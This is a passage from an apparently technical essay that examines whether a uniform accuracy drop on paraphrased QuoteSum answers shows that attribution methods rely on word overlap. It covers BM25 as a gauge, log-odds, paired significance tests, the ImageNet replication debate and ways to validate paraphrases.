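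The appendix also reports no check that the paraphrases kept their meaning. If GPT-4 had turned "a storm flooded the lamp room" into "bad weather caused flooding", Passages 2 and 3 would support the span equally well, but the gold source would still be Passage 2. A method that picked Passage 3 would lose a point for a reasonable answer. Some of the drop could therefore come from labels that paraphrasing made unreliable. People would have to read a sample of the paraphrases to find out how much.

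GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had the two highest scores on the original answers, are missing from the new table. Their results would have been especially useful because they were the only methods that could read the passages and the answer together and respond to an instruction. GPT-4 might have had an advantage, since it had reworded the answers itself. Phukan and colleagues don't say why they left the two models out.

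Comparing layers on the paraphrased answers would also have helped. In the larger models, layer 0 favours exact matches and ignores context. If it had remained the most accurate layer, the names that survived paraphrasing were probably often enough to find the source. A sharp drop in its accuracy while the middle layers stayed accurate would have shown that the deeper layers contribute something that token matching cannot.

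VERI-GRAN has no paraphrased version. Its test set has only 320 spans, so rewording it would have taken little work, and the same rule might have made a much harder test there. In QuoteSum, the source has to be picked from three or four passages, while in VERI-GRAN it has to be picked from about 69 sentences from the web pages behind an answer. A page about the Skerry lighthouse would probably mention Skerry in many of its sentences, so keeping the name would help much less in identifying the right one.

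### Later work

Three later papers that test the hidden-state method don't use the paraphrased QuoteSum answers. Ding et al. and Xiao et al. both used the original answers. Ding et al. listed their evaluation's focus on verbatim spans as a limitation and left more abstractive answers, which are written in new words, to future work.

This may be partly because Phukan and colleagues announced the release of VERI-GRAN but not of the paraphrased answers. They did print the prompt, so other researchers could make a similar set, although a different version of GPT-4 would produce different wording.

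Reproducing the scores is harder. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) found no source code for the hidden-state method, so they wrote their own version for *LAQuer*. Xiao and colleagues noted that the original paper doesn't give the number of anchor tokens or the window length. They tried two values of each on VERI-GRAN, and the choice changed accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points, depending on the model. Paraphrasing lowered some methods' scores on QuoteSum by about the same amount.

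On the original QuoteSum answers, the re-runs fell short of the 2024 scores by far more, 9.2 points when Xiao and colleagues used Mistral and 10.4 when Ding and colleagues used Llama2. These gaps don't invalidate the drops in the 2024 table, as long as each method ran with the same settings on both versions of the answers. But anyone repeating the experiment would have to score both versions again, because differences between implementations could easily hide the effect of the paraphrasing.

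Hirsch and colleagues used a different method to get answers that don't copy their sources. They broke summaries and long answers written by language models into single facts and asked for the source of each one. In one example, an answer about labelling genetically modified food includes the words "They deserve to know what they are eating". The supporting source reads, "They have a right to know what is in their food". The two share only one content word, "know", and no name connects them. Before searching for a source, their system rewrites such a fact so that it makes sense on its own, replacing "They" with "consumers". They found that these rewritten facts are still particularly difficult to attribute.

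## What can be inferred when every method falls by about the same amount?

A uniform drop, in which every method's score falls by about the same amount, is compatible with at least four explanations. One is that all the methods work alike and lose equally when shared words disappear. A more modest one is that the paraphrases were too easy, which is how Phukan and colleagues interpreted the nearly equal losses on QuoteSum.

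### Four possible causes

All the methods may rely on shared words to the same degree. An embedding retriever can in principle work without shared words, but in practice it may depend on them as heavily as BM25 does. If so, a thorough paraphrase should lower every score substantially, and most of the losses should come from the spans that lost the most shared words.

The paraphrases may instead have kept too many of the words that identify the source passage. If "Skerry" and "1931" are still in the answer, any method can find Passage 2, however it handles the rest of the span. All the scores then fall a little, and real differences between methods would appear only after a more thorough paraphrase.

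Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the original or may no longer match their gold source. If a reworded span no longer identifies one passage, as with "bad weather caused flooding", no method can do better than guessing, and human readers would make the same mistakes.

The answers may also have become harder for reasons unrelated to word overlap, for example because GPT-4 writes longer or stiffer phrases than QuoteSum's human writers did. A control paraphrase that reorders the words without replacing any could test for this. Reordering leaves BM25's scores unchanged, so if another method does worse on the reordered version, missing words can't explain the drop.

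| Cause of the drop | BM25 | Other methods | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reliance on shared words | falls a long way | fall as far as BM25 | no change |
| Too few useful words removed | falls a little | fall a little | no change |
| Lost meaning or gold source | falls | fall, the accurate ones most | fall |
| Harder for unrelated reasons | little change if the words stay | fall even if the words stay | may fall slightly |

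Several of these explanations can be true at once. The scores of the methods under study fall in every row, so the BM25 column is more useful for distinguishing between the explanations.

### BM25 as a gauge

A paraphrase test leaves the passages unchanged, so BM25's score for a span can change only if the span's words change. How far BM25 falls therefore shows how much useful overlap the paraphrasing removed. A count of shared words would not show this, because losing shared words doesn't lower BM25's performance as long as the names that identify a single passage remain.

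On QuoteSum, BM25 lost 1.73 points, only 4% of its original lead of about 42 points over guessing. A method that used words exactly as BM25 does would also have lost 1.73 points, while one that needed no shared words would have lost nothing. The test could therefore separate these two methods by only 1.73 points, and almost any other effect of the paraphrasing could be that large.

This counts against reading the result as equal reliance on overlap, since the paraphrases hardly tested that reliance.

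The scores also limit how much of the drop can come from spoiled gold sources. Suppose the paraphrases left a share s of the spans with no identifiable source, so that every method had to guess on them. A method with accuracy p would lose s × (p − 1/3), so the most accurate methods would lose the most. MonoT5 started at 89.24% and lost 0.78 points, so s is at most 0.78 / 55.9, or 1.4%, unless gains on other spans offset part of its loss. Spoiling 1.4% of the spans would lower BM25's accuracy by about 0.6 points, roughly a third of its actual drop.

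BM25 doesn't detect every way a paraphrase can make attribution harder. It matches single words, so a paraphrase that splits up a copied phrase but keeps its words would leave BM25's score unchanged while defeating a program that searches for exact phrases. BM25 also ignores new words that occur in none of the passages, whereas in the hidden-state method every new word shifts the average vector of the span and may pull it towards the wrong passage. That could be one reason why all four hidden-state models lost more than BM25. Running an exact-phrase matcher alongside BM25 would detect the loss of copied phrases.

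BM25's accuracy can also fall because the paraphrase adds misleading overlap. If a paraphrase happens to use a word from another passage, such as "harbour" in the lighthouse example, BM25 may switch to that passage even though the useful words are still there.

### Dilution

The BM25 gauge gives an average over all the spans, including those that GPT-4 left alone. Let a be the share of spans that changed, and let d be a method's drop on those spans. If the results on all the other spans stayed the same, then

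total drop = a × d

For example, if the share of spans that were changed, a, is a tenth, then BM25's drop in accuracy on those spans, d, is 17.3 points. The share can't be much smaller than 4%, because at 4% BM25 would have to fall to guessing on the changed spans, assuming it had been about as accurate on them as on the rest.

Dilution also shrinks the differences between methods, so small drops look alike partly because they are all close to zero. If a tenth of the spans changed and the formula held for every method, GTR and MonoT5 lost 7.8 points on the changed spans, BM25 lost 17.3, Mistral-7b lost 28.9 and OPT-350m lost 41.1, which would put OPT-350m close to guessing. Averaging these uneven drops with the 90% of spans that stayed the same gives the published figures of 0.78 to 4.11.

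The formula should hold for BM25 as long as the query is the span alone. It may fail for the hidden-state methods, since rewording one span also changes the vectors of the spans after it. Writing u for the drop on unchanged spans, the total becomes

total drop = a × d + (1 − a) × u

For Mistral-7b, the total is 2.89. If a is again a tenth and the unchanged spans lost 1 point, the changed ones lost 19.9, which is more than BM25's 17.3. If the unchanged spans lost 2 points, the changed ones lost only 10.9. The two methods' losses on changed spans are equal when Mistral-7b's unchanged spans lost about 1.3 points. So we can't tell from the published averages whether Mistral-7b handles reworded text better or worse than BM25, which is what the experiment was meant to find out.

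Looking only at the first marked span of each answer would partly solve the problem. The passages and the question come before the answer in the prompt, so their vectors stay the same. GPT-4 had instructions to reword only the marked spans. If it followed them, a first span that it left unchanged has exactly the same hidden states in both versions, so any loss on first spans must come from the ones it reworded.

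### Points or log-odds

Whether drops are uniform also depends on the unit used to measure them. Falling from 90% to 87% and falling from 75% to 72% are both drops of 3 points, but the first raises the number of errors by 30% and the second by only 12%. Log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for an accuracy p, take this difference into account, because equal changes in log-odds multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by the same factor.

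The last column of the table gives the drop each method would have had if its log-odds had fallen as much as BM25's.

| Method | Drop in points | Loss in log-odds | Increase in errors | Drop in points at BM25's log-odds loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 0.78 | 0.04 | 3% | 1.87 |
| MonoT5 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 7% | 0.92 |
| BM25 | 1.73 | 0.09 | 7% | 1.73 |
| Hidden states, Llama-7b | 1.77 | 0.15 | 14% | 1.04 |
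| Hidden states, OPT-350m | 4.11 | 0.21 | 17% | 1.75 |
| Hidden states, Yi-6b | 2.25 | 0.22 | 21% | 0.92 |
| Hidden states, Mistral-7b | 2.89 | 0.29 | 29% | 0.86 |

BM25 and Llama-7b lost almost the same number of points, but Llama-7b lost 1.7 times as much in log-odds. BM25 lost more than twice as many points as MonoT5, although their losses in log-odds were nearly equal. OPT-350m had the largest drop in points but only the third largest in log-odds.

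The right unit for comparing the drops depends on what the paraphrasing did. If it spoiled a fixed share of the spans, each method should lose points in proportion to how far it scored above chance. If it made all the spans slightly harder, the losses should be closer to equal in log-odds. Nobody knows which happened on QuoteSum, so any claim that the drops are uniform should include the unit. The gap between the two groups of methods is clearer in log-odds, where the three retrieval methods lost 0.04 to 0.09 and the four hidden-state models lost 0.15 to 0.29.

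### Paired tests

Some of these differences may also be noise. Phukan and colleagues don't give the number of spans, so the calculations here use 6,000, a rough estimate from the size of QuoteSum's test set.

Naively treating the two versions of the answers as separate samples gives BM25's drop a standard error of 0.79 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 3.3 points. GTR's drop of 0.78 points would then be indistinguishable from zero.

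But the two samples contain the same spans, and most of them probably have the same result both times. A paired test uses only the spans whose result changed. Let b be the number that a method got right before paraphrasing and wrong afterwards, and c the number that went the other way. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, uses

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance. A drop of 1.73 points in 6,000 spans is a net loss of 104. If BM25 lost 104 spans and gained none, z is 10.2. If it lost 352 and gained 248, for a total of 600 changes, z is 4.2. GTR had a net loss of 47 spans, so with 600 changes its z would be 1.9, just short of the usual threshold. The same drop in accuracy can be very strong or fairly weak evidence, depending on how many results changed in each direction.

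One can test for a differential drop, a fall that is larger for some methods than for others, by comparing two methods span by span. For each method, a span gets a value of 1 if the method went from right to wrong on it, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. One method's value is then subtracted from the other's on every span. The average of these differences is the gap between the two drops, and their spread determines the gap's standard error.

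Mistral-7b lost 1.16 points more than BM25, or 70 spans out of the assumed 6,000. If we also assume that each method's result changed on 600 spans, independently of the other's, the standard error of the difference is about √1,200, or 35 spans. This gives a z of 2.0, which is borderline. OPT-350m lost 200 spans more than GTR, which gives a z of 5.8. On these assumptions, the seven drops are not all equal, though many of the individual comparisons are inconclusive.

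A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two drops are equal. The drops for Llama-7b and BM25 differ by 0.04 points, but under the same assumptions the 95% interval extends 1.1 points to each side. If only a tenth of the spans were reworded and the rest kept their results, that margin corresponds to 11 points on the reworded spans. To show that the drops are uniform, a researcher would have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the interval contains only smaller differences.

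These figures probably understate the uncertainty because the 6,000 spans are not independent. Spans from the same answer share their passages and come from one run of the paraphrasing model. A common solution is to resample whole questions many times, with all their spans, and measure how much the drops vary. Seven methods also give 21 pairs to compare, so about one pair would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all the drops were truly equal.

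### The ImageNet replication

Computer vision researchers had a similar puzzle with much larger drops. They have long tested object-recognition programs on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but their ranking barely changed. Sampling error with 10,000 photographs is at most about 1 point, so it could not explain the drop.

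One possible explanation for the drop was that models had overfit to the old test photographs, which researchers had been tuning against for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues reasoned that later models had gone through more tuning and should therefore lose more on the new set. Instead, the more accurate models lost slightly less, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The team concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder, but conceded that their data could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

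Which model lost more also depends on the unit. The best model on the original test set fell 10.7 percentage points, from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, a much older network, fell 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%. In log-odds, however, the best model lost 0.62 and AlexNet lost 0.50.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a pattern could arise, though they stress that it is only an illustration. In the model, a program's chance of answering correctly depends on its skill minus the photograph's difficulty. If the new photographs are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, all the programs lose the same amount on the probit scale, a close relative of log-odds, and their order stays the same. A harder test is therefore enough to produce a uniform drop in this model, even if the programs share no flaw.

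A small change in how the photographs were selected made the test harder. In both the original project and the replication, paid annotators judged whether each photograph showed the object named in its label. The share who said yes is the photograph's selection frequency. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when they matched the original's selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower when they required a frequency of at least 70%, and 2.1 points higher when they chose the photographs with the highest frequencies.

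The 11.8-point drop was odd because that set was supposed to match the original in this respect. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to noise in the matching. Only about ten annotators had judged each photograph, so a measured frequency could easily be too high or too low. Most of the Flickr candidates were less clear than the photographs in ImageNet, so when one measured, say, 75%, that figure was often too high by chance. Matching on measured frequencies therefore selected photographs that were harder than they appeared.

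Engstrom and colleagues had 40 annotators judge each photograph again. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the difference, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The better models' advantage also became uncertain, because each additional point on the old set now corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one.

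They found signs of the same bias in the original team's own data. Using five annotators per photograph instead of ten, which makes the matching noisier, widened the gap from 12 points to 14. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, real differences between the photographs, or unmodelled biases.

Both teams thus thought that the new photographs were harder, but Recht and colleagues took the drop to show that the models were fragile, since even a careful replication lowered their accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the way the new photographs were selected. More accuracy scores would not have settled this disagreement, but a second measurement of the photographs themselves helped. The equivalent for QuoteSum would be to measure how much each span changed and whether its gold source was still correct.

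### Benchmarks with paraphrased questions

More recent studies have reworded the questions in language model benchmarks, mainly because of concerns about memorisation. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model may have memorised their wording and may do worse when it changes. The concern about shared words in attribution is similar, and similar drops across models raise the same problem of interpretation.

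In the largest of these studies, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had a small GPT-4o model write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested 34 models. On MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, 5 stayed about the same and 1 improved. The models kept nearly the same order on all six benchmarks, with Kendall's tau (a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical) above 0.9 on each.

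Lunardi and colleagues suggest that memorisation may be part of the reason, because more models tended to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. However, the correlation was −0.33 across only six benchmarks and was not significant. Changed meanings could equally account for some of the drop, since the team left manual checks of the paraphrases to future work. The random selection of wordings also diluted the drop, because it sometimes picked the original question. Finally, the team had no counterpart to BM25, such as a model known to answer purely from memorised wording, so it is hard to say how much the paraphrases would have hurt such a model.

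Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, compared two 7-billion-parameter models on school science questions and found drops of 6 to 10 points. He describes the similar losses as a shared vulnerability. But each model answered paraphrases written by the other, so the two never saw the same reworded questions. Differences in how the models paraphrase could therefore hide a difference in how well they answer reworded questions, or make one appear where none exists. He also used the original question whenever a paraphrase repeatedly failed his automatic checks, which makes the measured drop smaller by an unknown amount.

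The samples were also small, about 300 questions each. On the easier set, one model lost 6 points and the other lost 10. If we assume that each model's result changed on 15% of the questions, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The two models could be equally fragile, or one could lose far more than the other. Navarro Carranza reports no significance tests, but he did find some questions that a model got right only after rewording. The number of such questions is c in the paired test.

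*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines these opposing changes in 13 models on four benchmarks that require models to write their own answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model's average accuracy over all wordings of a question was 3.3 to 6.4 points below its original accuracy, which is about as uniform as drops get in this literature.

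Faghih and colleagues also scored each GSM8K question by the majority result over all its wordings, which makes the drop look less like a general weakness. By that measure, one model gained 1.5 points and the others lost between 0.1 and 3.3. So the models often failed on one or two versions of a question and succeeded on the rest. Fragile models could produce this pattern, but so could a few bad paraphrases. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of paraphrases meant exactly the same thing as the original, depending on the benchmark. The remaining 2% to 8% would cause a drop of about this size if the models failed on most of them.

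On two other benchmarks, some scores rose and others fell, so a paraphrase doesn't always make a question harder. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the average accuracy over all wordings was 2.9 points higher than on the original wording for one Qwen 3 model and 3.9 points lower for a larger one. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the changes ranged from a gain of 3.2 points to a loss of 7.3. Faghih and colleagues used only 152 of those problems, so a change of 3 points is about five questions, and some of the gains may be chance.

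The averages also hide many changes on individual questions. One small Qwen model had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA before and after paraphrasing, based on the majority result, but its grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed on 23% of the questions. An unchanged score therefore doesn't show that a model is unaffected by wording, and two models with equal drops may be failing on different questions.

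The same caution applies when researchers take a stable score as good news. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots let stored facts about a user distort their answers. Failure rates stayed consistent when the researchers paraphrased the users' queries, and they cite this as part of their evidence that the benchmark measures something deeper than surface wording. That evidence is stronger the more the paraphrases differed from the originals. On one part of the benchmark, most of the 18 models also failed more than 95% of the time, so those rates had little room to rise.

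### When a uniform drop is informative

In a different, hypothetical outcome on QuoteSum, BM25 falls from 76% to 40%, close to guessing, and MonoT5 and the hidden-state models fall to about the same level. Human readers given the paraphrased answers still choose the gold passage as often as before, and a control paraphrase that only reorders the words has no effect. It would then be reasonable to infer that all these methods had depended on shared words. If MonoT5 had instead stayed at 85% while BM25 fell to 40%, it would be reasonable to infer that MonoT5 had not depended on them.

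The actual QuoteSum drops show only that the reworded answers were slightly harder for these seven methods. They don't show that the methods rely equally on overlap, because the test was so mild that even a method that relied only on overlap lost under two points.

If the methods stay in the same order, a uniform drop gives some support for still ranking them with the original benchmark, at least for answers reworded to a similar degree. QuoteSum offers only partial support for this, since two of the hidden-state models fell behind retrieval methods they had originally beaten.

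## How should the paraphrases be made and checked?

A good paraphrase test on QuoteSum would greatly lower BM25's score while still letting human readers find the right passage. GPT-4's rewording, which left names intact, lowered the score by less than two points. A model can easily lower it further by replacing more words, but it is harder to do so without changing what a span means or which passage supports it.

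### What to reword

Rewording the answer leaves the candidate pool unchanged, so any change in score comes from the answer. A test needs one version that rewords all the spans at once, as in the 2024 test, and another that rewords one span at a time. When only one span changes, the text before it stays the same, so the span's hidden states differ only because of its own new words. But the neighbouring spans are still copied, and a method that reads the whole sentence can use them to find the source. Ding and colleagues gained about 13 points on QuoteSum by using the whole sentence.

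Rewording the passages is riskier. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, machine-translated the passages of a reading-comprehension dataset into another language and back, using twelve languages in turn. The F1 score of RoBERTa-large, a question-answering model, fell by 1.6% with Spanish and by 20.1% with Hindi. They then sampled 247 questions that the model had answered correctly only before the rewording. People could still answer just 53 of them. The other failures are no evidence that the model handles paraphrase badly. (The share of damaged items among all the reworded ones was probably lower, since the sample contained only failures, and current language models would damage fewer passages than the translation systems of 2023.)

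Rewording the question doesn't test whether a method relies on words shared by the answer span and the source passages, because those words don't change. It can serve as a control for methods that take the question as input. If a method chooses a different passage when only the question's wording changes, some of its drop in performance on reworded answers may be due to general instability.

### Names and numbers

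Few names and numbers have exact equivalents. "A dozen fishing boats" can become "twelve fishing vessels", but any rewording of "1874" is vaguer or less natural. Loose equivalents can also mislead automatic checks. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a source supports a claim. The model accepted, with a confidence of 0.92, a claim that a drug cut mortality by 30% when the source gave the reduction as "approximately one-third". Its output described the two figures as equivalent.

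Human reviewers can apply a stricter rule. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) instructed native speakers to reject any paraphrase that changed a number or changed or omitted a name. Under that rule, reviewers would reject a paraphrase that replaced "Skerry" with "the island", even if only one passage mentions an island.

It is safer to keep names and numbers in the paraphrases but score the spans that have them separately from those that don't. A single average can hide BM25's failures on spans without a name.

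### How strongly, and how many versions

Heavier rewriting tends to produce more faulty paraphrases. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), human annotators judged paraphrases written by ChatGPT and DeepSeek. DeepSeek made larger edits, changing 22% of the tokens in a dialect task compared with ChatGPT's 5%, and a smaller share of its paraphrases were valid. The type of change also mattered. When the models had to switch sentences between active and passive voice, only about 33% of ChatGPT's attempts and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid. Most of those errors were failures to follow the instruction, so the meaning may often have survived. Switching the voice is a natural way to make control paraphrases, because it reorders a sentence while keeping its content words. Current models would probably do it better, but their output still needs checking.

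Generating several candidates per input makes it more likely that at least one is valid. For synonym substitution, 62% of the paraphrases were valid, but 98% of the inputs got at least one valid version. If candidates failed independently, four per input would be enough to reach 98%, since 1 − 0.38⁴ ≈ 0.98.

The choice among candidate paraphrases must not depend on how any tested method performs. Wu and colleagues built their final test set from items on which RoBERTa-large had failed, so that model's fall from 100 to 14.9 F1 was largely a result of the selection. Five other models lost between 42% and 50% of their scores on these items, which had already been selected for being hard. GPT-3.5 had also screened the items for whether a person could still answer them, with a precision of 0.69, so perhaps three in ten were unsuitable. These drops are therefore a poor estimate of how much paraphrasing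 lowers scores in general.

Using several versions of each span also makes the result depend less on any one wording. Lunardi and colleagues compared each model's answers to an original question and five paraphrases of it. On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions for only about 70% to 85% of the questions.

They also used the results to check the paraphrases indirectly. Models gave more distinct answers as the number of versions grew, and average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the last paraphrase. Neither finding shows that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, because faulty paraphrases would also produce more distinct answers, and five equally faulty versions would have equal accuracy.

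### Which model rewrites

A model that both rewrites the answers and is tested on them may have an advantage, so the rewriter should not be among the methods compared. Machine-written text may also suit some retrievers better than others.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested retrievers on a mixture of human-written passages and machine-written versions of the same content. Huang and colleagues scored the top five results from −1 (all machine-written) to 1 (all human-written), weighting higher places more. A list with machine-written passages in first, third and fifth place would score −0.28. Five embedding retrievers trained on relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer a query, scored below zero on all 14 datasets, from −0.01 to −0.34. Eight other retrievers gave mixed results.

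The bias seems to come from training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) studied Contriever, a retriever first trained without relevance labels. At that stage it favoured human-written text on both their datasets. After further training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with labelled passages, it favoured machine-written text on both.

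It is less clear why training has this effect. Huang and colleagues point out that passages labelled relevant resemble machine-written ones in some ways, such as being easier for a language model to predict. But the correlation between predictability and the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in absolute value. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own encoders and found that it agreed with relevance at a rate close to chance.

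How the bias affects a paraphrase test depends on which candidates a machine wrote:

- If a model rewrites only the gold passage, a biased retriever ranks that passage higher, which hides part of any real drop.
- If a model writes only the distractors, the bias makes the drop look larger.
- If a model rewrites every passage, no candidate has a special advantage.

The QuoteSum test changed only the answers. All the candidates were still ordinary Wikipedia text, so the bias these studies measured could not have favoured one candidate over another.

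Neither study tested machine-written queries, but in attribution the reworded span is the query. GTR and MonoT5, the two methods whose scores fell least on QuoteSum, were both trained on MS MARCO. Perhaps they handle the fluent, regular wording of a GPT-4 paraphrase better than other methods do. To test this, people could reword some of the same spans. If the advantage depends on machine style, it should shrink on the human paraphrases.

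### Measuring the remaining overlap

A report on a paraphrase test should give each span's lexical overlap with its gold passage before and after rewording. Fixed thresholds borrowed from other tasks are a poor substitute for these measurements, as a recent example shows.

Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, built a system that traces sentences in an AI agent's output to its inputs. They tested it on 71 Chinese sentences that a Qwen model had written in answer to ten questions, with real web pages as sources. Word-based similarity was very low, averaging about 0.05 on a score based on edit distance (the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other) and about 0.03 on one based on BM25. The scores fell below the published thresholds, about 0.51 for plagiarism screening and 0.80 for near-duplicates, on 69 and 67 of the sentences respectively.

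Hou and colleagues conclude that this "rules out cheap lexical shortcuts", but the figures don't support a claim this strong. The thresholds are for deciding whether a text is a copy, whereas an attribution method only has to rank the right source above the others. A score of 0.05 for the right source is enough if every other candidate gets 0.01. Hou and colleagues don't report how often BM25 would have chosen the right source.

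The low scores may not all come from paraphrasing. Some of the 71 sentences had no web source because their content came from the user's prompt or the model itself. A large difference in length can also lower the scores. A 30-character sentence compared with a 3,000-character page has an edit-distance similarity of at most 0.01, even when the page contains it word for word. Hou and colleagues don't specify how much of each page the word-based scores covered.

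Comparing the same span with the same passage before and after rewording avoids these problems. Token-Jaccard overlap measures the loss of single words, and the longest shared run of words measures the loss of copied phrases. BM25's accuracy then shows whether the lost words were useful for identifying the source.

### Can an embedding score check the meaning?

A second test by Hou and colleagues gives reason to doubt that embedding similarity can confirm that a paraphrase kept its meaning. They replaced 25%, 50% and 75% of the tokens in a text at random and compared each result with the original. At 75%, word-based similarity had fallen from 1.00 to 0.26, roughly the share of tokens left, while embedding similarity had fallen only to 0.95. They describe this as graceful degradation.

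Passage 2 of the lighthouse example has eight content words. Replacing six of them at random could give "The violin left Tuesday in 1931 after a cabbage borrowed the marble treaty." A robust measure of meaning still gives a high score when only the wording changes. These replacements also destroy the meaning, so a score of 0.95 would suggest that the measure is insensitive to meaning.

To judge how insensitive the encoder is to scrambling, we need to know how similar it rates two unrelated sentences, which Hou and colleagues don't report. A score of 0.95 is close to the bottom of the scale if unrelated sentences score 0.93, but if they score 0.10, it means the encoder treats the scrambled text as almost identical to the original.

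The paper also reports that real answer sentences had an average similarity of only 0.21 to the best-matching stretch of their source, which suggests a low baseline. Compared with the 0.95 for scrambled text, this would mean that scrambled text is far closer to its original than a real answer is to its source. But the two figures may not be comparable, because the system uses one set of vectors for words and another for sentences, and the paper doesn't state which produced the 0.95.

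Anyone who wants to use an embedding score as a check should first test it on pairs whose relation is known. For Passage 2, these could include a careful paraphrase, the scrambled sentence above, an unrelated sentence, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as "The keeper left Skerry in 1931 before a storm flooded the lamp room." The score is usable only if the paraphrase scores highest. The near-copy is the hardest to reject because it differs from the original by one word.

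### Meaning in both directions

Two texts have the same meaning if each implies the other. Checking only one direction lets through paraphrases that are too vague or that add something. The table shows both checks for four invented rewordings. The first three reword "a storm flooded the lamp room" and the last rewords "in 1931". Overlap is token-Jaccard overlap with Passage 2.

| Rewording | Overlap | Original implies rewording | Rewording implies original | Supporting passages |
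|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tempest swamped the lantern chamber | 0 | yes | yes | 2 |
| a storm caused flooding | 0.10 | yes | no | 2 and 3 |
| a storm drove seawater into the lantern chamber | 0.08 | no | yes | none in full |
| during 1931 | 0.13 | yes | yes | 2 and 3 |

Passage 2 supports "A storm caused flooding," so a check that tests only whether the rewording follows from the original accepts it. But the rewording leaves out the lamp room, so it also fits Passage 3, just as "bad weather caused flooding" did. The first rewording shares no words with Passage 2 and still fits only that passage, so low overlap isn't the cause.

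The seawater version, used earlier as an example of rewording, fails the check in the other direction because Passage 2 doesn't mention the sea, and rain could have flooded the room.

The last row passes both checks but is still ambiguous, like the repeated strings that Phukan and colleagues found in QuoteSum. A test must therefore also check that the gold source is the only correct source, and this check should start with the original spans.

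An entailment model can run the two-way check automatically, but it will also reject some fair paraphrases. In one case Yuan and colleagues describe, the claim was that a policy "was implemented to reduce emissions", and the source reported a regulation "enacted with the goal of lowering greenhouse gas output". The benchmark labeled the claim as supported by the source, but SEVA rejected the claim because "emissions" is a broader term than "greenhouse gas output".

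SEVA's objection to the wording has some basis, since "emissions" can include soot. A strict two-way check might reject the pair for the same reason. But attribution requires only that the source support the claim, and cutting greenhouse gases does reduce emissions. Most readers would also take "emissions" in that sentence to mean greenhouse gases. A failed two-way check is therefore a good reason to have a person review the paraphrase, since the failure alone doesn't justify discarding it.

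Discarding the paraphrases SEVA rejects would also remove many sound ones. On a benchmark of 1,590 claims, SEVA wrongly rejected 35.9% of the supported claims and accepted 25.4% of the unsupported ones. If 90% of a set of paraphrases were sound and the same error rates applied, filtering would reduce the faulty share from 10% to about 4% but discard over a third of the sound paraphrases. If the filter rejects heavily reworded spans most often, as the emissions case suggests, the remaining paraphrases would be closer to the original wording and the test would be weaker. Better verifiers exist, such as the larger MiniCheck (F1 of 81.2, compared with 69.0 for SEVA), but any filter with this tendency would distort the test in the same way.

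### Human review

The reviewers in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* supplied a corrected paraphrase whenever they rejected one. The researchers flagged the corrections and kept every item, so the difficult items stayed in the dataset. The reviewers had to look for changed names and numbers, flipped negations, changes from "may" to "will", reversed comparisons, and omissions that weakened a claim.

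Each item needs more than one reviewer, because reviewers make mistakes. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Vietnamese Sentence Paraphrases* (2025) had three annotators judge each pair and kept those that at least two approved. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

Planted errors show whether reviewers are paying attention. In one task for *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), each volunteer judged 100 pairs. Eighty had passed an automatic filter, ten had failed it, and ten were deliberate mismatches. Including pairs that failed the filter shows how often its rejections are wrong.

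For attribution, reviewers should see the reworded span, the question and all the passages, but not the gold label. They should mark every passage that supports the span, which checks correctness and uniqueness together. The sample should include both spans that the methods got right and spans they got wrong.

A smaller drop in accuracy requires checking a larger sample. If 5% of the spans have lost their source, a method with 90% accuracy on QuoteSum loses about 2.8 points for that reason alone. That would obscure the 2024 result but hardly matter next to a drop of 30 points. If a random sample of n items contains no faults, the fault rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a clean sample of 300 would limit it to about 1%.

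### Intervals for the drop

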